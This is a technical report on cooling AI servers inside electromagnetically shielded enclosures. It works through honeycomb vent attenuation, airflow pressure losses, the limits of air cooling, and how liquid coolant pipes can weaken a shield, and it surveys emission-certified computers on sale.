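NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a server of this kind. According to NVIDIA's published figures, it has eight GPUs, draws up to 14.3 kW and moves 1,550 cubic feet of air a minute (0.73 m³/s). At full power, the air warms by about 16°C. If the air entered evenly across the whole 444 by 482 mm front, it would move at 3.4 m/s, but drives, ports and frames block part of the front, so the air moves faster through the gaps.

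Manufacturers have already enlarged their servers to make room for this air. Supermicro redesigned its chassis to be 10U tall so that it could handle the heat of eight air-cooled B200 GPUs. Shorter servers have less frontal area for air to enter. Supermicro's *IoT SuperServer SYS-422GB-NRT* (2026) describes a 4U server that holds up to eight double-width GPUs and has a front of 437 by 178 mm. The server's power supplies can deliver 9.6 kW with one in reserve. At that load, air warming by 15°C would have to enter at 6.8 m/s, even if the whole front were open.

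### From cell size to attenuation

A honeycomb vent is a panel of narrow metal tubes, called cells, each of which acts as a waveguide below cut-off. A cell's width sets its cut-off frequency, and the ratio of its length to its width sets the attenuation well below that frequency.

TE Connectivity's *Air Ventilation Panels for RFI/EMI Shielding* recommends cells at least three times as long as they are wide, and preferably four times. A common cell is 3.2 mm (an eighth of an inch) wide, or 12.7 mm long at the preferred ratio. Treated as a round tube, it has a cut-off frequency of about 55 GHz. At 10 GHz it weakens a signal by about 31 dB for every 3.2 mm of length, or about 126 dB over the full length. A 4.8 mm wide cell has a lower cut-off of 37 GHz.

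Real panels can fall well short of this figure. Thousands of cells leak at once, and the metal strips that form them may not make good electrical contact with each other. Holland Shielding's *Honeycomb vents 9500* (2026) gives laboratory measurements at 10 GHz for panels whose standard cell width is 3.2 mm:

| Honeycomb | Attenuation at 10 GHz |
|---|---|
| One layer, 6.35 mm thick | 61 dB |
| One layer, 12.7 mm thick | 80 dB |
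| Crossed layers of 6.35 mm | 82 dB |
| Crossed layers, 54 mm thick | 90 dB |

The thinnest panel comes close to the 63 dB that the formula predicts, but the 12.7 mm panel is 46 dB below its prediction. Ordinary aluminium honeycomb blocks waves of one orientation better than another. Parker Chomerics' *SHIELD-CELL & OMNI-CELL* describes a panel with two thin layers set at right angles, which evens this out without making the panel thicker. Beyond that, extra depth adds little shielding. The 54 mm panel is only 8 dB better than the crossed layers of 6.35 mm, and it still doesn't reach the 100 dB that NSA 94-106 requires.

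ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026) rates a soldered steel panel with 3.2 mm cells at 120 dB up to 18 GHz and 100 dB at 40 GHz. Steel attenuates magnetic fields at 20 kHz by 120 dB, compared with 70 dB for brass. An owner who wants a 100 dB enclosure should therefore specify the metal and the joints as well as the cell size.

### From air speed to pressure drop

Narrow cells resist the air. For smooth flow, the pressure lost to friction in a round tube of length $L$ and width $d$ is:

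$$\Delta p = \frac{32\,\mu L v}{d^2}$$

Here $v$ is the air speed and $\mu$ is the viscosity of air, about 0.000018 Pa·s. Doubling the length of a cell doubles the friction, while halving its width at the same length quadruples it. Halving both length and width doubles the cut-off frequency and the friction, but leaves the attenuation at frequencies well below the cut-off unchanged.

For a 3.2 mm cell 12.7 mm long, the formula gives about 2 Pa at 3 m/s. The published drop is higher, probably because air also loses pressure as it squeezes into the cells and forms eddies on leaving them. ETS-Lindgren lists these values, converted here to metric units:

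| Air speed | 3.2 mm cells | 4.8 mm cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 6 Pa | 4 Pa |
| 3.0 m/s | 9 Pa | 6 Pa |
| 4.1 m/s | 11 Pa | 9 Pa |
| 5.1 m/s | 15 Pa | 12 Pa |

These pressures are small, since 10 Pa is about the pressure under one millimetre of water. If an owner covers the whole front and back of a DGX B200 with the 3.2 mm steel panel, air moving at 3.4 m/s loses a little under 10 Pa at each panel, or about 19 Pa in total. Pushing 0.73 m³ of air a second against 19 Pa takes 14 watts. Even if the fans turn only 40% of their electricity into useful airflow, the vents require about 35 watts of fan power, or a quarter of one per cent of the server's power.

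A clean 120 dB vent therefore restricts airflow only a little if it covers the whole face. Buyers may still have trouble meeting a specification. NAVFAC limits the pressure drop across vents in its welded rooms to 5 Pa at 3 m/s, and both of these panels exceed that.

Wider cells resist airflow much less but work only at lower frequencies. Pang and Chae (2017), in *Evaluation of Local Loss Coefficients for Different Waveguide-Below-Cutoff (WBC) Arrays*, simulated a 30 cm square duct with hexagonal cells 30 mm across, meant to protect buildings from electromagnetic pulses at frequencies up to 1.5 GHz. When they lengthened the cells to raise the attenuation from 80 to 140 dB, the resistance rose by 71%, but only to about 1 Pa at 3 m/s. Cells this wide have a cut-off of roughly 6 GHz, so they can't be used in a room that must be shielded at 10 GHz.

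### What a loss of airflow costs

The fans inside a server already work against the resistance of its heatsinks and cables. NVIDIA doesn't list this resistance for the DGX B200, so this estimate assumes 300 Pa at full flow. If the fans keep producing the same total pressure, two clean vents adding 19 Pa would reduce the flow by about 3%.

A dust filter can restrict airflow more than the honeycomb does. In its manual for a shielded cabinet, Enconnex (2024) lists a pressure drop of 0.13 inches of water, or 32 Pa, for a clean half-inch filter, but doesn't give the air speed. Such a filter and the two vents would together reduce airflow by about 8%. Without a filter, dust would settle in the honeycomb cells. Enconnex tells owners to blow out the honeycomb with compressed air every three or four months, or as needed.

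Vents that cover only part of the front also need more fan pressure. If they cover half of it, the same airflow has to pass through them twice as fast as it would if they covered the whole front.

If airflow drops by 10%, the air warms by about 11% more, because the same heat goes into less air. A temperature rise of 15°C becomes 16.7°C. The fans can restore the flow by spinning 11% faster, but fan power grows roughly with the cube of speed, so they would use about 37% more electricity.

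*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much that is. It compares two unshielded servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, one cooled by air and the other mostly by liquid. In a two-hour stress test, the air-cooled server drew 8.16 kW and the other 6.99 kW. Much of the difference came from the fans, though the servers also had different processors. If the fans used about 1.2 kW, running them 11% faster would take another 400 to 450 watts, about 5% of the server's power. This extra power would also become heat.

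If the fans are already at full speed, the chips get hotter and may slow down to protect themselves. In the stress test, the air-cooled GPUs reached 72°C and the liquid-cooled ones 50°C. The air-cooled ones did about 15% less work, which Latif and colleagues attributed mainly to lower clock speeds. But when they ran the more realistic task of training five language models, the two servers' computing speeds differed by 1% or less. An extra degree or two behind a vent should therefore make little difference to this kind of work, at least in a room as cool as theirs (21 to 22°C).

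Hot exhaust returning to the intake is a greater danger. If a cabinet's fans move less air than the servers inside it do, the servers draw in some of their own exhaust. Newer servers tolerate warm intake air less well. NVIDIA allows intake air of up to 35°C for the DGX B200 but only 30°C for the newer DGX B300, which draws 14.5 kW.

The owner of a certified server has fewer ways to fix such a problem. Under rules like Germany's, fitting a stronger model of fan would make the server a new product.

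### Vents in a room wall

In a shielded room, the servers keep their open fronts and backs, and air crosses the shield through vents in the walls or ceiling. These vents can be larger than the servers' fronts because they don't share space with drives and ports. Separate fans can push air through the vents, so the servers' fans don't have to work harder.

Ten DGX B200 servers need 7.3 m³ of air per second. At 2 m/s, the intake and exhaust vents must each have an area of 3.7 m², equal to a square about 1.9 m on a side. With 3.2 mm cells, the total pressure drop across the two vents is about 12 Pa. Fans with 50% efficiency would need less than 200 W to overcome this, compared with the 143 kW the servers draw.

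A room vent is also easier to keep sealed, because builders can solder or weld it into the wall and nobody has to move it again. A vent on a server or cabinet may sit in a door or panel that technicians open for repairs, with a gasket as the only seal.

The default ventilation of a shielded room is far too weak for AI servers. NAVFAC asks for exhaust fans that can change the air 15 times an hour, although it tells designers to calculate the real need. In a room of 50 m² with a 3 m ceiling, that is about 0.63 m³ a second, which would remove 11 kW with a 15°C rise, not enough to cool a single DGX B200 at full load. The smallest vent NAVFAC permits, 30 cm square, would pass enough air to remove about 5 kW at an air speed of 3 m/s. The exhaust fan is mounted and powered outside the shield, so it doesn't need a power-line filter.

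At very high densities, air cooling can require more vent area than a shielded room's walls provide. The group of eight NVL72 racks that NVIDIA rates at 1.2 megawatts fits into a room with a floor area of about 20 m². If air moving at 2 m/s had to remove all of that heat, the vents would need about 66 m², but the room's walls, at 3 m high, have only about 54 m².

The owner can avoid large vents by keeping the hot air inside the room. Latif and colleagues tested an air-cooled server in a rack whose rear door held a heat exchanger that passed the heat to chilled water. In a shielded room with this arrangement, water pipes carry the heat through the wall, and the vents only need to supply fresh air for people.

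### What makers of shielded computers publish

No one appears to have published measurements of chip temperature or throttling for an AI server in a shielded cabinet, or for any certified computer. Microwaves & RF gives the dimensions and processor type of Equipto's Level A computer but no temperature, noise or heat figures. For cabinets, a few sellers state how much heat the ventilation can handle:

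| Enclosure | Stated cooling capacity |
|---|---|
| Shielded rack inside a safe, 21U, 2008 | 1.2 kW |
| Raymond EMC QuietShield cabinet | 3.5, 7 or 10.5 kW |
| Enconnex cabinet, 42U | Up to 10 kW |

The first figure comes from APC Technology Group's *Tempest Information Processing System Security Container*. The safe around that rack is sealed, and a heat exchanger has to pass the heat through its wall, so the vents are not the only limit on cooling. A resale listing on Used-Line gives the figures for the Raymond cabinet as 12,000, 24,000 and 36,000 BTU.

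Enconnex gives the most detail and sells its cabinet specifically as a defence against side-channel attacks, with 85 dB of attenuation at 2.45 and 5.3 GHz. Each door has five honeycomb vents, each about 41 by 25 cm, and the rear door has ten fans. Enconnex rates the cabinet for 10 kW "with a 25° delta", without saying whether it means Celsius or Fahrenheit. Removing that much heat would take 0.33 m³ of air a second if it means Celsius and 0.60 if it means Fahrenheit. The fans' listed flow adds up to 1.1 m³ a second, roughly two to three times what is needed. Resistance from the vents, filters and equipment inside may reduce the actual flow, or Enconnex may have left a margin.

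Such a cabinet could cool one of the H100 servers in Latif and colleagues' test, but not a DGX B200. The room around the cabinet must also stay below 29°C.

The cabinet's own fans should be fairly quiet. Each produces 52 decibels, and all ten together produce about 62, because ten equal sources are 10 decibels louder than one. The servers inside are likely to be much louder. According to Business Today's *Nvidia says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026), NVIDIA puts fan noise in air-cooled data centres at 85 decibels or more. None of these sellers publishes noise figures for a loaded cabinet.

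### Where air cooling stops being practical

The limit for a low-emission box follows from its area, the air speed and the temperature rise. A reasonable set of assumptions is:

- vents cover two-thirds of the front and of the back, with the rest taken up by ports, drives, power inlets and frames
- the air moves through them at no more than 4 m/s, where two clean panels with 3.2 mm cells take about 22 Pa
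- the air warms by 15°C

The air passing through each square metre of front can then remove about 48 kW of heat. The second column of figures shows how much power real servers of each size can draw. For the 4U and 5U models, this is the capacity of their power supplies, excluding spares, so the actual draw may be lower.

| Size of box | Limit with shielded vents | Power of a commercial server |
|---|---|---|
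| 4U | 4 kW | Up to 9.6 kW |
| 5U | 5 kW | Up to 10.8 kW |
| 10U | 10 kW | 14.3 kW (DGX B200) |

The 5U figures are based on the dimensions and power supplies listed in Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-522GA-NRT* (2026). As a rule of thumb, air can remove about 1 kW of heat from a low-emission box for each rack unit of height. A DGX B200 uses about 1.8 kW per accelerator, including each one's share of the processors, memory and fans, so a 10U box could hold five such accelerators instead of eight.

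The limit is a matter of judgement, because designers can choose less cautious assumptions. At 5.1 m/s, the highest speed in ETS-Lindgren's table, the 10U box could shed 13 kW. If instead the air warmed by 20°C rather than 15°C, the box could shed nearly 14 kW. Neither change is quite enough for a DGX B200. Both together would be, but the fans would be louder, the chips would run hotter, and there would be little margin for dust. A designer could also make the box taller than the server inside it, but it would take up more rack space.

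A whole cabinet has more vent area. At the same air speed and temperature rise, air flowing through the Enconnex cabinet's vents could remove about 37 kW of heat, without dust filters and with much stronger fans. That is enough for two DGX B200 servers but less than a third of what an NVL72 rack draws.

According to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, the eight-GPU server in Nvidia's newest line, Rubin, draws about 24 kW in a 2U case and has no air-cooled version. Cooling it with air that warms by 15°C would require air to flow through the entire front of the case at more than 30 m/s, close to hurricane force. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the entire Rubin platform as liquid-cooled, so running it behind a shield requires a way for liquid to pass through the shield.

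## Liquid cooling through a shielded wall

For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water carries away about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air. Liquid cooling therefore needs much smaller openings than air cooling, and the newest AI hardware hardly needs vents. But a pipe full of water can let out radio waves that an empty pipe would block. A 50 mm coolant pipe weakens the shield between about 0.4 and 3 GHz. Dividing the flow among narrow tubes should prevent this and takes very little extra pumping power, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on an AI enclosure.

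### How much heat current hardware produces

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026), NVIDIA's October datasheet rates a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at 156, 187 or 227 kW, depending on the operating profile. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW. The only figure for a single Rubin GPU, 2.3 kW, comes from a hosting company's blog post, Meghali's *Why NVIDIA Vera Rubin Needs Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers* (2026). It is plausible, because 72 such GPUs would draw 166 kW, leaving 61 kW of the 227 kW for the rest of the rack.

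For the previous generation, TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000* gives a power of 1.4 kW per Blackwell Ultra GPU, and the personal blog manishklach gives about 142 kW for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs.

The planned Kyber rack will hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* puts each at 3.6 kW, or 518 kW for all 144. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, which projects that denser racks will need about 600 kW. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported an analyst firm's claim that the rack was delayed. Nvidia denied this, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, and in December Voltgrid News still listed the rack for the second half of 2027.

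| System | Power per GPU | Total power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | – | 125 to 135 kW | Liquid and air |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1.4 kW | About 142 kW | Liquid and air |
| Eight-GPU Rubin server | 2.3 kW | About 24 kW | Liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2.3 kW | 156 to 227 kW | Liquid |
| Kyber, planned | 3.6 kW | About 600 kW | Liquid |

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,180 joules. If the water warms by 10°C, a 130 kW rack needs 3.1 litres a second, which a 50 mm pipe carries at about 1.6 m/s. A 227 kW rack needs 5.4 litres a second, or 2.8 m/s in the same pipe. NVIDIA describes a similar temperature rise for Rubin, with coolant entering at up to 45°C and leaving at about 55°C. Rubin's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, which carries slightly less heat than water, so the flow would have to be about 4% higher.

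### The heat that stays in the air

In liquid-cooled servers before Rubin, NVIDIA put cold plates on the GPUs and CPUs and cooled the other parts with air. For the GB300 rack, manishklach lists these parts as the optical transceivers, the drives, the power distribution boards and the busbar that carries current down the rack. NVIDIA does not say how much of the heat they produce. If they produce 15%, a 130 kW rack still releases about 20 kW into the air.

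Removing 20 kW with air that warms by 15°C takes 1.1 m³ of air per second. The Enconnex cabinet's vents are large enough for that flow, but the cabinet would need stronger fans.

The alternative is to close the vents and cool the air with a water-fed heat exchanger inside the shield. This takes about half a litre of water a second, and the water has to be cooler than the air. manishklach gives a coolant supply of 30 to 35°C for the GB300. Coolant at that temperature could cool the air only to the high thirties. If the drives and transceivers need air at 35°C or less, the owner has to bring in a separate supply of colder water.

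Rubin avoids most of this problem because liquid cools all its chips and networking parts. Warm surfaces will still heat the air a little. If 1% of a 227 kW rack's heat escaped this way, that would be 2.3 kW. A plain metal wall in still air sheds roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room, so a sealed cabinet with 8 m² of wall would have to run about 28°C hotter than the room to shed that heat. A small heat exchanger would be safer, and could also cool any ordinary network switch the owner puts inside the shield.

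### Why water weakens the shield

An empty metal pipe 50 mm wide blocks radio waves below its cut-off of about 3.5 GHz. Filling the pipe with water lowers the cut-off to about 0.4 GHz, because waves travel about nine times more slowly in water, which shortens their wavelength and lets them fit into a narrower pipe. The factor of nine is the square root of water's relative permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field, which is about 80. ekfoxgear's *How to Select the Right Hydronic Waveguide Size* gives a cut-off of about 770 MHz for a water-filled one-inch pipe.

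Water also absorbs radio waves. Its molecules turn to follow the electric field, but at gigahertz frequencies they lag behind it, which converts some of the wave's energy into heat. *Correlation between Macroscopic and Microscopic Relaxation Dynamics of Water* (2023) measured this loss from 50 MHz to 1.2 THz and found that it peaks near 20 GHz at room temperature. *Electromagnetic-radiation absorption of water* (2016) found that the peak moves to higher frequencies as water warms. Hot coolant therefore absorbs less than cold water at the frequencies that matter here, so the worst case is a system at full load.

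Both effects fit into one formula for the loss along a pipe of width $d$:

$$\text{loss in dB per metre} = 8.686 \cdot \mathrm{Re}\sqrt{\left(\frac{3.682}{d}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}\right)^2 \varepsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, $c$ is the speed of light, Re means the real part, and $\varepsilon$ is the permittivity of the liquid, a complex number whose imaginary part represents absorption. Below the cut-off, the first term is larger and the wave decays even in a liquid that absorbs nothing, while above it only absorption weakens the wave.

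*Boundary-Induced Embedded Eigenstate in a Single Resonator for Advanced Sensing* (2021) gives an equation for the permittivity of water at different temperatures. One sign in the printed version is wrong. With that corrected, the equation puts the absorption peak at 19 GHz at 25°C, close to the measured value. For a 50 mm pipe, the results are:

| Frequency | Loss per metre, water at 25°C | Loss per metre, water at 50°C |
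|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GHz | 620 dB | 620 dB |
| 0.3 GHz | 420 dB | 450 dB |
| 0.5 GHz | 16 dB | 10 dB |
| 1 GHz | 43 dB | 23 dB |
| 2 GHz | 160 dB | 87 dB |
| 3 GHz | 350 dB | 190 dB |
| 10 GHz | 3,400 dB | 2,000 dB |

Suppose the pipe runs through half a metre of metal at the wall and the owner wants 100 dB of attenuation. The pipe then has to provide 200 dB per metre. With water at 50°C, it provides less than that at frequencies from about 0.4 GHz to just over 3 GHz. For example, the 2.5 GHz clock signal of an RTX 4090 would lose only about 67 dB along the half metre.

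Two experiments support these calculated losses. Cote (2019), in *Downhole RF Communication*, tried to send radio signals along a water-filled steel drill pipe about 10 cm wide. He found a cut-off of 193 MHz, as the theory predicts. At 225 MHz, the signal lost 5.7 dB per metre, and he attributed 4.7 dB of that to the water and the rest to the steel. The formula gives 4.3 dB for the water. Cote tested only two lengths of water-filled pipe, but he did get a signal through, which suggests that a water-filled cooling pipe could also carry signals out of a shielded room.

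The other experiment used a much wider pipe, 25 cm across. Yoon, Son and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of the Electromagnetic Pulse Shield Effectiveness of the Wave-guided Below Cutoff*, studied how to bring water into a military command post without letting in an electromagnetic pulse. The pipe shielded worse filled with groundwater than empty below about 458 MHz, and better from about 640 MHz. This is roughly what the two effects should produce, since an empty pipe of that width stops blocking waves at about 700 MHz. But the pipe was only half as long as it was wide, so the test is weak evidence about long, narrow tubes.

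Real coolant probably absorbs more than pure water, because it contains corrosion inhibitors that conduct electricity. An illustrative conductivity of 0.1 siemens per metre would add about 20 dB of loss per metre at 1 GHz. When Cote filled his pipe with 5% salt water, which is far more conductive, almost nothing got through. An owner shouldn't count on this extra loss without measuring it, since the conductivity can change whenever someone tops up or replaces the coolant.

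### Narrower tubes or longer pipes

Narrowing the tube raises its cut-off into the range where water absorbs strongly. The weakest point moves to a higher frequency, and the loss there rises with the inverse square of the width. Halving the width of a tube therefore cuts the length it needs to a quarter. For water at 50°C, ignoring losses in the metal:

| Tube width | Weakest frequency | Loss per metre there | Length for 100 dB |
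|---|---|---|---|
| 127 mm | 0.2 GHz | 1.5 dB | 66 m |
| 50 mm | 0.5 GHz | 10 dB | 10 m |
| 25 mm | 1.0 GHz | 39 dB | 2.6 m |
| 10 mm | 2.6 GHz | 240 dB | 41 cm |
| 6 mm | 4.3 GHz | 680 dB | 15 cm |

About 70 tubes of 6 mm diameter have the same total area as one 50 mm pipe. In the worst case, with all their fields in step, 70 tubes would leak 37 dB more than a single tube. Making them 21 cm long instead of 15 cm more than offsets the increase.

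Pushing 3.1 litres of water a second through these tubes takes about 3 kPa of pressure, including the losses at both ends. That is about 10 watts of pumping power in each direction, for a rack that draws 130 kW. Upkeep is a more serious problem, because dirt or corrosion can block a 6 mm tube. The owner would need a strainer upstream and a way to clean it.

Designers who treat liquid like air can badly overestimate how much these tubes weaken a signal. *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook on grounding and shielding, limits its formulas for these tubes to air-filled ones at least three times as long as they are wide. An air-filled tube 6 mm wide and 30 mm long, like the fibre entry described earlier, weakens a 10 GHz signal by 150 dB. The same tube full of warm water would weaken a 4.3 GHz signal by only about 20 dB.

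Off-the-shelf parts can have the same weakness. ETS-Lindgren's *Waveguide Feed-through (Pipe Penetrations)* (2012) offers honeycomb inserts for its pipe fittings but lists the cut-offs of the empty pipes, such as 6.9 GHz for a one-inch pipe. In *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide*, Faust and Aloi tested a commercial pipe of this size for use with liquid-cooled electronics. The pipe was 10 cm long, and its honeycomb insert was a quarter as long. The insert's cells were wider than the catalogue stated, so its cut-off was about 25 GHz instead of the 30 GHz they expected.

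Faust and Aloi tested the pipe only with air in it and left liquids for future work. By the formula above, filling it with warm water would reduce its attenuation to little more than 30 dB near 3.3 GHz. They cite a 1984 study of tubes filled with various fluids, but describe its data as limited and say it went no higher than 7.5 GHz. A buyer should therefore ask for a test with the actual coolant in the pipe.

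A long pipe can replace the narrow tubes if it is metal along its whole length. For a 50 mm pipe, 10 metres would be enough. But NAVFAC requires a non-conducting section in each pipe outside the shield, and a signal inside the pipe can escape there. The full length of metal pipe therefore has to fit inside the enclosure, which is possible in a large room but not in a cabinet. The 127 mm pipes of a large cooling system would need 66 metres, which is impractical even in most rooms.

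A third option is to let only heat cross the shield. In a plate heat exchanger, thin metal sheets separate two streams of water. If the builder bonds the exchanger into the wall, with the servers' coolant on one side and the building's water on the other, no liquid crosses the wall. A stainless steel sheet 0.35 mm thick absorbs more than 200 dB at 1 GHz. At much lower frequencies the steel absorbs less, but the waves can't travel far along the water-filled pipes that lead to it. The design depends on sound joints, and the extra heat exchange leaves the servers' coolant a few degrees warmer.

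### Hoses, joints and the outside of the pipe

Radio waves get into the coolant where the plumbing isn't metal. Inside a rack, flexible hoses usually connect the trays to the main pipes, and manishklach counts about 450 quick-release couplings in a GB300 rack. Vera Rubin's trays plug into fixed connections instead of hoses, which removes many of these entry points. An owner should still assume that signals from the servers reach the coolant, and design the pipe section that passes through the wall to stop them.

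A rubber or plastic hose should never pass through the shield by itself, because it would leave a hole as wide as the hose. It has to end at a metal tube or run inside one. As with the fibre entries, nothing conductive may run inside that tube, including a temperature sensor's wire or the steel spiral in a reinforced hose.

Stray currents from the servers flow along the outside of the pipe and continue through the wall unless the pipe makes contact with the shield all the way round. A welded or brazed joint lasts, whereas a clamp or gasket can corrode and lose contact.

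The non-conducting section outside the wall is less effective when filled with coolant, because the coolant conducts electricity. At a coolant conductivity of 0.1 siemens per metre, a 15 cm length of filled 50 mm hose has a resistance of about 760 ohms, which is far more than a metal pipe but not a complete electrical break. The plastic also has to withstand pressurised coolant at 55°C, which is close to the limit of ordinary PVC, so a more heat-resistant plastic such as PVDF is a better choice.

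ETS-Lindgren sells pipe fittings with insulating joints of this kind and describes them as suitable for non-conductive supplies such as fire-suppression lines, hydraulics and compressed air. It does not list coolant for AI hardware, which is another reason to ask for a test.

### Boxes without any vents

Rugged computers for military vehicles and aircraft, including some with GPUs, often have no vents. Their designers clamp the circuit boards to the case, and the case passes the heat to the air, a mounting plate or a liquid loop. Such a closed metal case is a good starting point for a low-emission box, but outside air can't remove much heat from it. A 4U box has about one square metre of surface and sheds about 300 watts when it is 30°C hotter than the room. Fins and an external fan might raise that figure to a kilowatt or so, which is less than one Blackwell Ultra GPU draws.

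Pressing the case against a liquid-cooled plate works much better. Hernandez (2023), an MIT thesis, examined this method for a sealed power converter meant for US Navy ships, because the Navy does not allow liquid inside the unit. The converter gives off about 10.7 kW of heat, all of which must cross a dry joint between the case and the plate. Hernandez tested only a computer model of half the unit, and a power converter spreads its heat over more parts than an AI server does.

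An eight-GPU Rubin server would push 24 kW of heat through a lid of about 0.35 m². If each square metre of the joint passed 5 kW per degree, an optimistic figure for a dry joint, the joint would make the chips about 14°C hotter. The owner could offset this by supplying coolant at 30°C instead of 45°C, which would take more refrigeration. Spreading the heat from eight small chips across the whole lid would raise their temperature further. This design would keep liquid out of the server's case, but nobody appears to sell an AI server built this way.

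Operators could also immerse the server in a tank of oil that does not conduct electricity. Tom's Hardware expects that some users of the 3.6 kW Rubin Ultra may need immersion. A steel tank with a well-bonded lid could serve as the shield, with a heat exchanger inside to transfer the heat to water. Oil is also easier to pipe through a shielded wall than water, because its permittivity of about 2.2 lowers a tube's cut-off frequency by only about a third. A 6 mm tube would still block waves up to about 20 GHz. The lid would be the weak point, since technicians have to open it for repairs and oil may get between the metal contacts that seal it. No shielding tests of such a tank with AI servers inside have been published, so its power limit is unknown.

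The most powerful design that works without air is NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy, which was announced on 1 December 2026 and is meant for space. Voltgrid News describes it as a version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 for SpaceX satellites, with 72 GPUs, no cables, and liquid loops that carry the heat to radiators. No part of the machine can rely on air for cooling in a vacuum, so the announcement is good evidence that a dense AI system needs no vents. However, NVIDIA has not given its power draw, the first launch is not due until 2027, and NVIDIA did not design it to limit emissions.

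### What remains for a server, a rack and a room

The table shows the water flow each system needs if the water absorbs all the system's heat and warms by 10°C, and the number of 6 mm tubes that would carry this flow at 1.6 m/s.

| System | Heat | Water per second | Tubes in each direction | Heat left in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU Rubin server | 24 kW | 0.57 litres | 13 | Very little |
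| GB200 rack | 130 kW | 3.1 litres | 70 | 20 kW, if 15% |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 5.4 litres | 120 | Very little |
| Eight Vera Rubin racks | 1,816 kW | 43 litres | 960 | Depends on the other equipment |

**A single server.** Liquid cooling removes the thermal limit on a low-emission box. The Rubin server sheds 12 kW per rack unit, compared with about 1 kW for air through shielded vents. For each direction of flow, its 13 tubes would fit into a metal block about 3 cm across and 15 to 20 cm long. The chips would run hardly any hotter in the box, because the coolant would reach them at the same temperature as it would without the box. NVIDIA says its processors keep their full performance with coolant entering at 45°C, but it says this about its ordinary racks. The tubes' shielding has only been calculated, and a builder would have to confirm it on a real box.

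A shielded cabinet around a GB200 or GB300 rack still needs vents or colder water to remove the heat that stays in the air. The 20 kW figure for that heat is based on an assumed share of the rack's total. An owner could measure the real share in a day by comparing the rack's electrical power with the heat its coolant carries away. A Vera Rubin rack has no fans and needs no vents for cooling, but most shielded cabinets on sale would need a new power supply and new pipe entries to hold one. A Kyber rack, at 600 kW, would need about 320 tubes in each direction, so an owner who expects to upgrade should leave space for them.

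A shielded room has plenty of wall space for pipes, and the servers inside run as they would in an unshielded hall. GIGABYTE lists a cooling unit that handles 1,800 kW, about enough for eight Vera Rubin racks, through five-inch connections. With pipes that wide, the coolant has to pass through the wall in narrow tubes or transfer its heat through a heat exchanger there. A round plate about 26 cm across would fit 960 tubes of 6 mm.

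Some air cooling will probably remain in the room. Supermicro allows 5 MW for a group of 1,152 Rubin GPUs, but the 16 racks holding them draw 3.6 MW at full power. Part of the other 1.4 MW runs cooling equipment that can stand outside the shield, and part runs storage and network machines that may still have fans. Heat exchangers inside the room can remove the heat from those machines.

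## Why AI servers are rarely sold with emission certificates

As of early December 2026, no company appears to advertise an emission-certified server with a data-centre GPU. The main reason is probably a lack of demand. Governments can put ordinary GPU servers in protected rooms, and the common security standards do not push AI companies to buy certified servers. Certification rules, yearly hardware generations and heat make a certified AI server harder to develop, but they don't fully explain why nobody seems to sell even a small one.

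### What is on sale

Specialist makers mostly sell office equipment. Eurotempest's *Company Presentation* (2026) describes a range covering almost every type of office device, including a workstation certified up to SDIP-27 Level A. Spectrum Control's *TEMPEST Hardened IT Equipment* lists PCs, laptops, monitors, printers, video-conferencing units, routers and switches, but has no category for servers. The Polish maker Siltec offers PCs at Levels A, B and C. Lightware has Level B certificates for video extenders and a video switcher.

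Certified workstations can be modest by AI standards. AYON CyberSecurity's *AY-7070-D1-L1* describes a US Level I machine with an Intel i5 or i7 processor and at most 1 GB of graphics memory. A small language model with a billion parameters needs about 2 GB of memory in 16-bit format.

Ordinary servers are tested for emissions, at least in Germany. BSI's *Liste abstrahlgeprüfter Produkte nach dem Nationalen Zonenmodell* (2020), a list of emission-tested products, has more than 60 pages of servers and network storage from makers such as Dell, HPE, Cisco and Supermicro. These machines passed for Zones 1 to 3, which have less strict limits than Level A. The GPUs on the list include gaming and workstation cards.

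| Machine | Certificate | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AYON CyberSecurity AY-7070-D1-L1 | US Level I | Intel i5 or i7, up to 1 GB of graphics memory |
| Eurotempest MRC-303F | TEMPEST, level not stated | Rugged rack computer with dedicated graphics |
| Dell PowerEdge R940 | German Zone 1 | Server with two 1,600-watt power supplies, no GPU listed |
| HP Z840 | German Zone 2 | Workstation with Quadro K5000 and P5000 cards |
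| Supermicro CSE-743 | German Zone 2 | Computer with one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti |

The Supermicro machine, tested in March 2020, appears to be the most powerful GPU computer with a publicly listed approval. Its graphics card draws about 250 watts, roughly a ninth of what a Rubin GPU draws.

More powerful machines may have certificates that are unpublished or hard to find. BSI's *List of emissions-tested hardware in accordance with the national zone model* (2025) is a newer edition, so a buyer should check it before assuming that no GPU server has passed. NATO's catalogue is less useful here because it lists vendors instead of products.

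### Rugged GPU servers pass a different test

Some military suppliers sell GPU servers that buyers could easily mistake for certified ones. Captec says its CRS-215 has a low electromagnetic signature and is "suitable for use in TEMPEST environments". 7StarLake's *AV600-D27* describes a sealed computer with an 80-watt Nvidia RTX A2000. Both companies cite MIL-STD-461, a US military standard for electromagnetic interference, but neither names a TEMPEST certificate.

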